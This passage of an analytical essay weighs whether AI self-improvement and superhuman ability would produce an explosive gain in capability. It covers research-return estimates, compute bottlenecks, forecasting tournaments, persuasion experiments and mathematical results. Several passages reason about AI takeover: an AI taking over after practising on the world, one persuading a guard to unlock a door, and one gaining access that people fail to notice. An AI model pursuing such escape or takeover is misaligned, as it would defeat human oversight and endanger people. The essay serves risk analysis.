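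The threshold makes little difference at first. An AI with r = 0.8 takes less than twice as long to improve a thousandfold as one with r = 1.2. If automating research made the first doubling take a month instead of a year, the AI with r = 0.8 would improve that much in 14 months. Defenders could therefore face a much stronger opponent within a couple of years, even if the explosion was certain to fizzle out.

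### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate *r* from history. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. So *r* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort.

Thorstad relies heavily on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that ideas are getting harder to find in many fields. In the best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put in about 18 times as much research effort. Thorstad's other examples include drugs, where new approvals per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

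These figures support Thorstad's argument less than they seem to. An 18-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so *r* is about 5. Falling productivity shows that *b* is greater than zero, but growth slows only if *b* is greater than *m*. If chips could have done chip research in proportion to their transistor counts, progress would have accelerated greatly until it met a physical limit. Chips could not do that research, and whether AI can is a separate question.

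Estimates from software are more relevant to AI than estimates from chips. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found an *r* of about 0.83 for computer chess, the field with the best data. They wrote it for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI and later published other estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden produced estimates for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. Tadepalli (2026) compares these estimates with a new one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

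| Research on | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several kinds of software | none | 1 to 4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

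Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but only one range is entirely above 1. Some estimates may also be too high. Erdil and colleagues warn that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overestimates the returns in chess substantially.

The inputs are uncertain as well. Tadepalli relies mainly on an estimate, based on the prices of freely available models, that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Other methods give rates of progress that differ by a factor of ten. The number of staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, but nobody outside the companies knows how many were researchers.

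Davidson and Houlden guessed that once AI had fully automated AI research, there would be about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. Experts in a 2025 METR survey were more cautious, giving a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%.

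### Many copies and better researchers

The simple model can't settle whether a larger number of researchers can make up for lower ability, because it assumes that they can. It counts research effort as one number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

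Tadepalli instead divides research into many necessary tasks. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. More copies help only with tasks the AI can already do. If people have to do 10% of the tasks, even unlimited copies can raise total research to no more than about 370 times what the human staff could do alone. The limit would be ten times under Amdahl's law, but Tadepalli's is higher because researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another.

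Gains in capability without gains in efficiency also fail to produce an explosion. As AI learns to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same machines over all of them, so the number of AI researchers never grows. An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

Tadepalli estimates how fast capability is growing using METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Excluding progress that came from more computing, the return on capability is about 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). The return on efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table above.

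Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the width of each input's range. The result also depends on METR's tasks being representative. They are mostly self-contained software problems, whereas a research programme includes work that nobody could time in this way.

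If the estimates are right, AI has been learning to do new tasks faster than it has been getting cheaper to run, and the supply of copies would hold back an explosion. According to the model, policymakers could then prevent an explosion by keeping the return on efficiency at or below 1, which would take a reduction of only about 6% from the central estimate. But the model can represent an AI that is better at a task than the best human only as one that does the task more cheaply. An AI that was far better than any person at judging which ideas to try would count as a larger number of ordinary researchers.

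### Experiments need computing too

AI researchers have to test their ideas on machines. If the number of researchers grew a millionfold while the number of machines stayed the same, most researchers might be waiting for a turn.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), or how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of thinking and experiments, weighted equally, and multiplies its thinking by a million. If σ is 0.5, its research effort doubles. If σ is 1, it rises 1,000-fold, and if σ is 2, it rises about 250,000-fold.

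Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted their spending heavily towards it. This suggests that computing and researchers can replace each other, with σ at about 2.6.

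But an experiment on a small model may not show what will work in a large one, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments each company could afford to run at close to the size of the best current models. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. That suggests thinking cannot replace such experiments at all. The estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically no different from zero.

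The two results lead to opposite conclusions. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition applies, and an explosion is possible whenever *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then keep accelerating only if *b* were negative, that is, if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion.

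Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that is almost the reverse: in 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if it was equally wrong for every company and year, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time.

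*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes an intermediate assumption for research in general. It sets σ at 1 and gives thinking an exponent of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of American research spending. A millionfold increase in thinking would then raise research effort about 16,000-fold. Although this bottleneck looks mild, it would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to 0.84, which is below the threshold of 1.

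The quality of the researchers could matter more here than anywhere else. Extra copies of a mediocre researcher would mostly lengthen the wait for computers, but a better researcher might choose better experiments, or predict the largest model's results from a model a thousandth of its size. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate assumes that AI would be no better at this than people.

### Whether efficiency depends on scale

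Some improvements to software help only if a company also has enormous computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining older types of language model with and without particular innovations, then projecting the differences up to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli's summary, the researchers could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of this was independent of scale.

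If only that part counted during an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of machines, efficiency would grow about 9% a year. Dividing that by the growth in research staff would give an *r* of about 0.1, so progress would slow almost immediately.

In an earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted curves to published results from many models and found instead that scale-dependent progress was negligible. Retraining models gives better evidence than comparing published ones, which differ in many ways at once. But the retraining experiments used small models, and the size of the effect at the largest scale is a projection.

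Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, but they suggest this was because companies were buying more computing power every year and looked for methods that would make good use of it. If the supply of machines stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that got more out of small training runs, as university laboratories do now. A long record of scale-dependent progress can't show how many such methods remain to be found.

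### What AI companies reported in 2026

The companies' own records show AI doing much more of the research than it did a year earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to having AI agents write entire files. It also reports that the speed-up Claude models achieve on training code has risen from about 3-fold to 52-fold. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Yet the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model that month, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

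These results are compatible. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Similarly, a 52-fold speed-up in one piece of code speeds up only the work that depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to measure and further progress then has to wait for the rest.

The 26% figure also needs some caution. Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far each was automated. It published only the totals, so nobody outside the company can check the ratings.

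OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's AI spending rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. OpenAI presumably thinks this spending is worthwhile, but both figures measure research inputs, and the return depends on the output.

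Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that return. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and ask how much one extra point speeds up research. They take *r* to be about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. Raising efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, one point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

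The recent figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI brought programmers little measurable benefit. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to compound growth of about 9% per point. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure is probably below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

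That conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If *r* were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, and a 9% return would be enough. But if Claude had only doubled productivity, the return would be 4.4% per point, which is below the threshold for either value of *r*.

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise in the return per point. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would have raised productivity by 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. In a note on the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

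Judgement may be improving along with coding. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of how well models and human researchers decide what to do next in a research project. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This kind of ability would ease the shortage of experiments, but outperforming humans in 64% of single decisions is still far from running a research programme.

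### What agents found with a larger budget

One experiment directly measured how much additional funding increases what AI researchers discover. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By the time of the experiment, contestants had made the training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contestants needed roughly 16 hours for each further 1% increase in speed, which cost about $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. They spent much of that time on ideas that failed.

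METR gave six AI models a version of the program that people had already improved 78 times, and up to $10,000 each to improve it further. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found some improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements for about the same price as before.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agents to robots in an orchard. Each robot quickly and cheaply picks every apple it can reach, but adding more robots of the same height doesn't help with the higher branches. In this contest, people achieved results that the agents could not at any price METR tested, which is close to a difference in kind in people's favor.

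The agents' poor results may not last. A more capable model could find many improvements that earlier models could not, so progress might come in jumps as each new model appeared. The agents also worked alone, on a program in which people had already made the obvious improvements. Their results support the view that better models matter more than extra copies at the edge of what is known, but they are little help in predicting how much better the next model will be.

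### Faster growth and a difference in kind

Even a reliable estimate of *r* well above 1 would not show that AI was heading for a difference in kind. In the growth model, *A* measures how much work an AI gets from its computing. If *A* rises a millionfold, the company could run a million times as many copies of the same mind. Whitfill and Wu note that explosive growth in *A* implies explosive growth in the number of AI researchers, but in their intelligence only if intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training computing increases. Chollet denies that it does, and the growth model does not test his claim.

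An *r* below 1 would not rule out a difference in kind either, because *r* describes the average return on many improvements. A single new method could let an AI solve problems that had been out of reach, as the elimination method does for puzzles with hundreds of switches, and the AI would still have that method if progress slowed afterwards.

A system might also become very good at improving AI without improving much at anything else. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most skills take practice, and that this practice requires contact with the world. AI can practise programming because programmers have left an enormous record of their work, but there is no comparable record of people negotiating with an armed group or running for president. Reed compares an AI that has only improved itself in a data centre to someone who spends weeks planning for a complicated board game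 and finds the plan useless within five minutes of play.

Reed argues that even if a sufficiently good learner would need very little practice, developers could not tell whether they had built one without real problems to test it on. He admits that much of this is speculative. His argument suggests a delay more than a permanent limit, because companies already sell AI to people who use it for real work, and some of those customers will share the results. If an AI had to practise on the world before taking it over, defenders might notice the attempts.

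If *r* did stay above 1 for long enough, a difference in kind would become harder to distinguish from a difference in scale. Today, no practical number of copies would be likely to solve a problem that each copy has a one in a trillion chance of solving. In the fastest case in the growth table, software improves a trillionfold in 14 years, so a trillion attempts would then take as much compute as one attempt did at the start, though the copies might still all miss the same things.

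## What superhuman ability has bought outside games

An AI that improves quickly in a data centre may still achieve little elsewhere if other tasks leave less room for improvement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this is common. They think chess is unusual because human limitations leave machines so much room to do better, and that in many other tasks trained people are already close to the lowest error possible. Their clearest test case, quoted by Noahpinion, is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at this, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

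### Why foresight is expensive

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know in advance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average. One who says 60% scores 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. The 60% forecast is off by ten percentage points, but even a perfect reasoner could improve on its score by only 0.01, because the other 0.21 comes from uncertainty that no one could remove in advance.

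Better data can reduce this error, but in some systems each improvement helps very little. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially, even if the forecaster knows the laws perfectly. If the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches one degree, then thermometers accurate to a thousandth of a degree allow a forecast of about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Each further thousandfold improvement in accuracy adds only ten more days, so the returns to better measurement are logarithmic. Thinking harder can't change this, because the doubling time is a property of the atmosphere. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit for real weather forecasts at about 15 days.

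Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply similar reasoning to strategy. They mention the unremarkable test scores of chief executives, but they mainly argue that uncertainty accumulates as a plan gets longer, so an AI's advantage over people who have good short-term AI tools should shrink. On this view, an AI could write better code than anyone alive and still be no better than people at running a ten-year conspiracy.

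Whether the advantage shrinks depends on the plan and on how one measures it. If an AI gets each step of a plan right 90% of the time and people get it right 80% of the time, a ten-step plan succeeds 35% of the time for the AI and 11% for people. With 30 steps, the figures are about 4% and 0.1%. The gap in percentage points is now small, but the AI is 34 times as likely to succeed. In a chaotic system, this ratio also falls to one, because beyond a certain date both sides are only guessing.

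But an agent rarely has to foresee a whole plan at the start. A ship's captain can't know the weather in the third week of a voyage, but can get a new forecast every morning and change course. In the temperature example, the forecaster with the better thermometers can see 20 days ahead throughout the voyage, while the other can see only ten. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest for plans that depend on an irreversible early decision.

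### AI against the best forecasters

Politics doesn't seem to be chaotic in the way the weather is. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting events. According to Hindustan Times, superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If errors about politics doubled every day, no realistic advantage in skill could have given them those 240 extra days. So within the human range, greater ability adds a lot of foresight, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about ability above that range.

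AI forecasters are mostly ordinary language models, which developers surround with software that finds news, divides up the research and combines several estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The forecaster read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes.

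The best direct comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for bots. A team of ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answers some of the same questions as a team of the ten best bots, which can't see the Pros' answers. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
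|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest difference is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

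Adding more bots helped only a little. In the spring, the best bot scored −4.5 alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. The additional bots were weaker, so this doesn't show what more copies of the best bot would have achieved.

A second, less direct comparison comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty.

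Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI is being compared with forecasts people made two years ago. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that developers now know what types of question to expect, and that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in very little time. The company has an obvious interest, but these objections are reasonable. The institute acknowledges the problem with the old baseline and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

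Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters receive this price along with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten it. The best AI system and the superforecasters came close, so copying the price would have matched them both. We would expect this if market prices were already near the irreducible error, but it could also happen if the forecasters relied heavily on the price.

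AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that anyone can enter. On 5 September 2026, an AI won it for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth. While the contest was still running, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that AIs held five of the top ten places. In the previous Cup, the best AI came third.

The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and many answer only a few questions, so beating most of them can make a bot look better than it is. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Metaculus's own bots beat about 97% of the 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but came only 33rd when compared with the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won in September, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand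 dollars on it, and he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Either money buys very little accuracy at this level or the final order was partly chance.

A small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money, though, because winnings compound. If the market price implies a 60% chance for the earlier event, whose true chance is 70%, a bettor who knows the true chance and stakes a quarter of their money each time will typically multiply it by 8.7 over a hundred independent bets like this one. Their Brier score is only 0.01 better than the market's. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what such systems usually earn. FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 in about three months.

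The largest gain so far is in speed and price. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes, about a thousandth of the time, and charges a few dollars. *Telling the Future*, by a forecaster who has worked with one of the startups, argues that speed also improves the forecasts, because an AI can do a proper analysis where people would run out of time and rely on judgement. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

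Someone planning a conflict needs a harder kind of forecast, about what would happen if they took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. No one has had time to test AI on questions that take years to resolve, and a forecaster at the startup Mantic thinks human judgement still has an advantage on those.

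So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up. AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, but no result shows it meaningfully ahead of them. But AI would also have to match people before overtaking them, and it was losing badly as recently as mid-2025. If the two stay about level for another two years while the models keep improving, irreducible error will be a much better explanation than it is now.

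### Persuasion

People seem to be further from any limit in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked by text with either an AI or a human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

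| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual persuader was reliably better than the AI. The returns continued past the top of the human range, since replacing a random member of the public with an elite debater added 3.6 points on this scale, and replacing the debater with an AI added another 4.6.

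The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

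This looks like speed superintelligence in one narrow task. Whether it is also a difference in kind depends on what several people could do together, but each debater in the experiment worked alone and could not paste in prepared text. A team of ten with a good library of arguments might have kept up with the AI.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, professional canvassers normally work face to face, and they may be less persuasive when typing.

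Earlier work by the same group seemed to point the other way. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages about American political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' small advantage seemed to come from staying on topic and writing coherently.

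The results are compatible, because the earlier experiment varied the size of the model and the later one compared AI with people. A single fixed message also gives a model no chance to answer objections or add facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), another paper from the group, concludes that even in conversation, future gains will probably come less from larger models than from better instructions and further training after the initial run. More computing may therefore improve persuasion only a little, while using a model well improves it a lot, so a cheap model with the right instructions could be nearly as dangerous as an expensive one.

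The effects faded quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. A few months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

The participants were also paid to have these conversations, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is much less serious than acting against one's own interests in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant. Nobody has measured whether an AI could persuade someone to do something like that, such as a guard unlocking a door.

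An AI would have many more attempts than a human persuader, though. A million 14-minute conversations would take 133 people a year, at 1,750 working hours each, while an AI with enough computers could hold them all in an afternoon. If it needed only one guard in a million to agree, its average effect would matter much less than its effect on the most gullible listener.

### Proofs and new ideas

Mathematics should show the effects of greater ability more clearly than forecasting or persuasion does, because it needs no data and has no irreducible error of this kind. Noah Smith reports on Noahpinion that in 2026 an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, open for 87 years, and that AI also settled an important question in quantum cryptography. He describes the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős as having become almost child's play for the best models.

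The conjecture is about when a calculation can be reversed. A polynomial in one variable whose slope is constant and not zero is a straight line, such as 3*x* + 2, so anyone who knows the output can work out the input. The conjecture claimed that a set of polynomials in several variables can also be reversed if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is constant and not zero. Refuting it requires finding polynomials that meet this condition but give the same output for two different inputs.

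Finding such polynomials is extremely hard, but a computer can check them with routine algebra. As with the repeated attempts discussed earlier, a quick and reliable check makes it practical to try an enormous number of candidates. Faster search could therefore explain the disproof. But there are infinitely many polynomials, and mathematicians with computers had looked for a counterexample for decades, so the AI presumably had better ideas about where to look. Terence Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution. This gives Deutsch some support, since people could apparently follow the idea once they had it, though with help.

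A long proof is much harder to check than a counterexample. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer verify every step. These are the most trustworthy, provided somebody has confirmed that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so they remain claims until mathematicians have checked them. The subjects include a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

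A mathematician who wrote two papers a year would need 361 years to produce 722. But this quantity is evidence of scale, because a mind that only combined known techniques very quickly could have produced it. A new method would be better evidence of quality, especially if mathematicians then used it to solve other problems, as students use elimination on equations its inventors never saw. It takes years to learn whether a method is useful in this way, and the results of 2026 are too recent to judge.

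Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* reports a common opinion among physicists that someone else would eventually have discovered Einstein's special theory of relativity, because there was already enough experimental evidence for it. But no observation at the time required his general theory, and without him it might have waited much longer. If an AI found a theory like general relativity, and experiments then confirmed it, faster search would be a much less convincing explanation for the discovery.

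### Skill at the laboratory bench

Knowing what to do is only part of the work in experimental science. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, but this difference could also have been chance.

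The trial measured how much now-outdated models helped beginners, so it is poor evidence about what current models could do for an experienced biologist, or about an AI that controlled the equipment itself. But models that did very well on written biology tests gave beginners in the lab at most a modest benefit. Some of what a biologist knows is manual skill, which a chatbot's advice doesn't easily replace.

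Companies can also have knowledge of this sort. Smith's example is Zeiss, the German firm that makes mirrors for the most advanced chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could explain how the firm makes mirrors this smooth, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. An AI could not work out these tricks however long it thought in a data centre. But Smith expects AI to learn them by recording what workers do and suggesting many small experiments, which he thinks depends more on handling a lot of data than on great intelligence. An AI would need this access to workers and experiments before it could make its own chips, and people would have to either grant the access or fail to notice it.

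### More code and slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and people didn't download correspondingly more software. This happened even though programming needs no laboratory, so we might expect greater ability to produce results almost immediately.

These figures are roughly what Amdahl's law would give if writing code were about 36% of the work behind each release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would produce 1.3 times as many releases. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing other people's changes. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report from October that also describes human review as the bottleneck.

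Much of this other work is thinking too, so the bottleneck may not last. A better model could also review code, if companies trusted it to. The count of releases also doesn't measure improvements in quality. Second Thoughts points out that skill compounds in large projects. A programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long over each one needs four times as long to finish. An AI that designed software better would avoid the unnecessary steps and might write less code than its predecessor.

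### When intelligence saturates

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu have built a model that applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Kording's post *Intelligence saturation* introduces it with the example of a baseball player. A better brain would help him predict where the ball is going, but his arms can move only so fast, so past some point more intelligence adds almost nothing. In the model, production needs both intelligence and physical inputs, such as machines, materials and people working in person. AI makes intelligence cheap, while the physical inputs grow slowly.

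As with research and computing, the size of the effect depends on how easily intelligence and physical inputs can replace each other. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, ten times as much intelligence raises output 1.8-fold, and no amount of intelligence can more than double it unless the physical inputs grow. With a high enough elasticity, there is no such ceiling. Kording writes that the elasticity could be measured for the economy, but nobody is doing so. For the values he and Marinescu consider realistic, AI has a large but limited effect, and wages may rise at first and then fall as people crowd into physical jobs.

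One of Kording's readers objects that software may now be the main limit on robots. If so, more intelligence would soon produce more physical work, and the two inputs wouldn't grow at such different rates. The model also describes existing goods and methods, but a smarter designer might find new ones. Kording is surely right that a car needs steel, but a design that needs half as much would have the same effect as doubling the supply.

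The economy so far looks more like Kording's picture than like an explosion. Smith believes AI is already smarter than people in many respects, but observes that most people live much as they did before. There has been no great disruption in employment, and productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. Smith quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who calls the arrival of superintelligence "kind of incremental" and argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts.

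The usual reply is that adoption lags behind ability. Smith cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames the slow effect on governance and other frictions. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners at first replaced only the steam engine, and later rearranged their buildings around the new machines. Companies that use AI to write code but still review it the old way may be at the same early stage.

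Slow adoption and saturation would look alike for the first few years. After that, if adoption is the problem, output should keep rising as companies reorganise, even if the models stop improving. A shortage of physical inputs should instead make output stall until there are more machines and robots, even if the models improve a great deal.

In a conflict, slow adoption would not protect people from an AI acting on its own. The AI would still need the machines, but it would not have to wait for customers, managers or regulators to change their habits.
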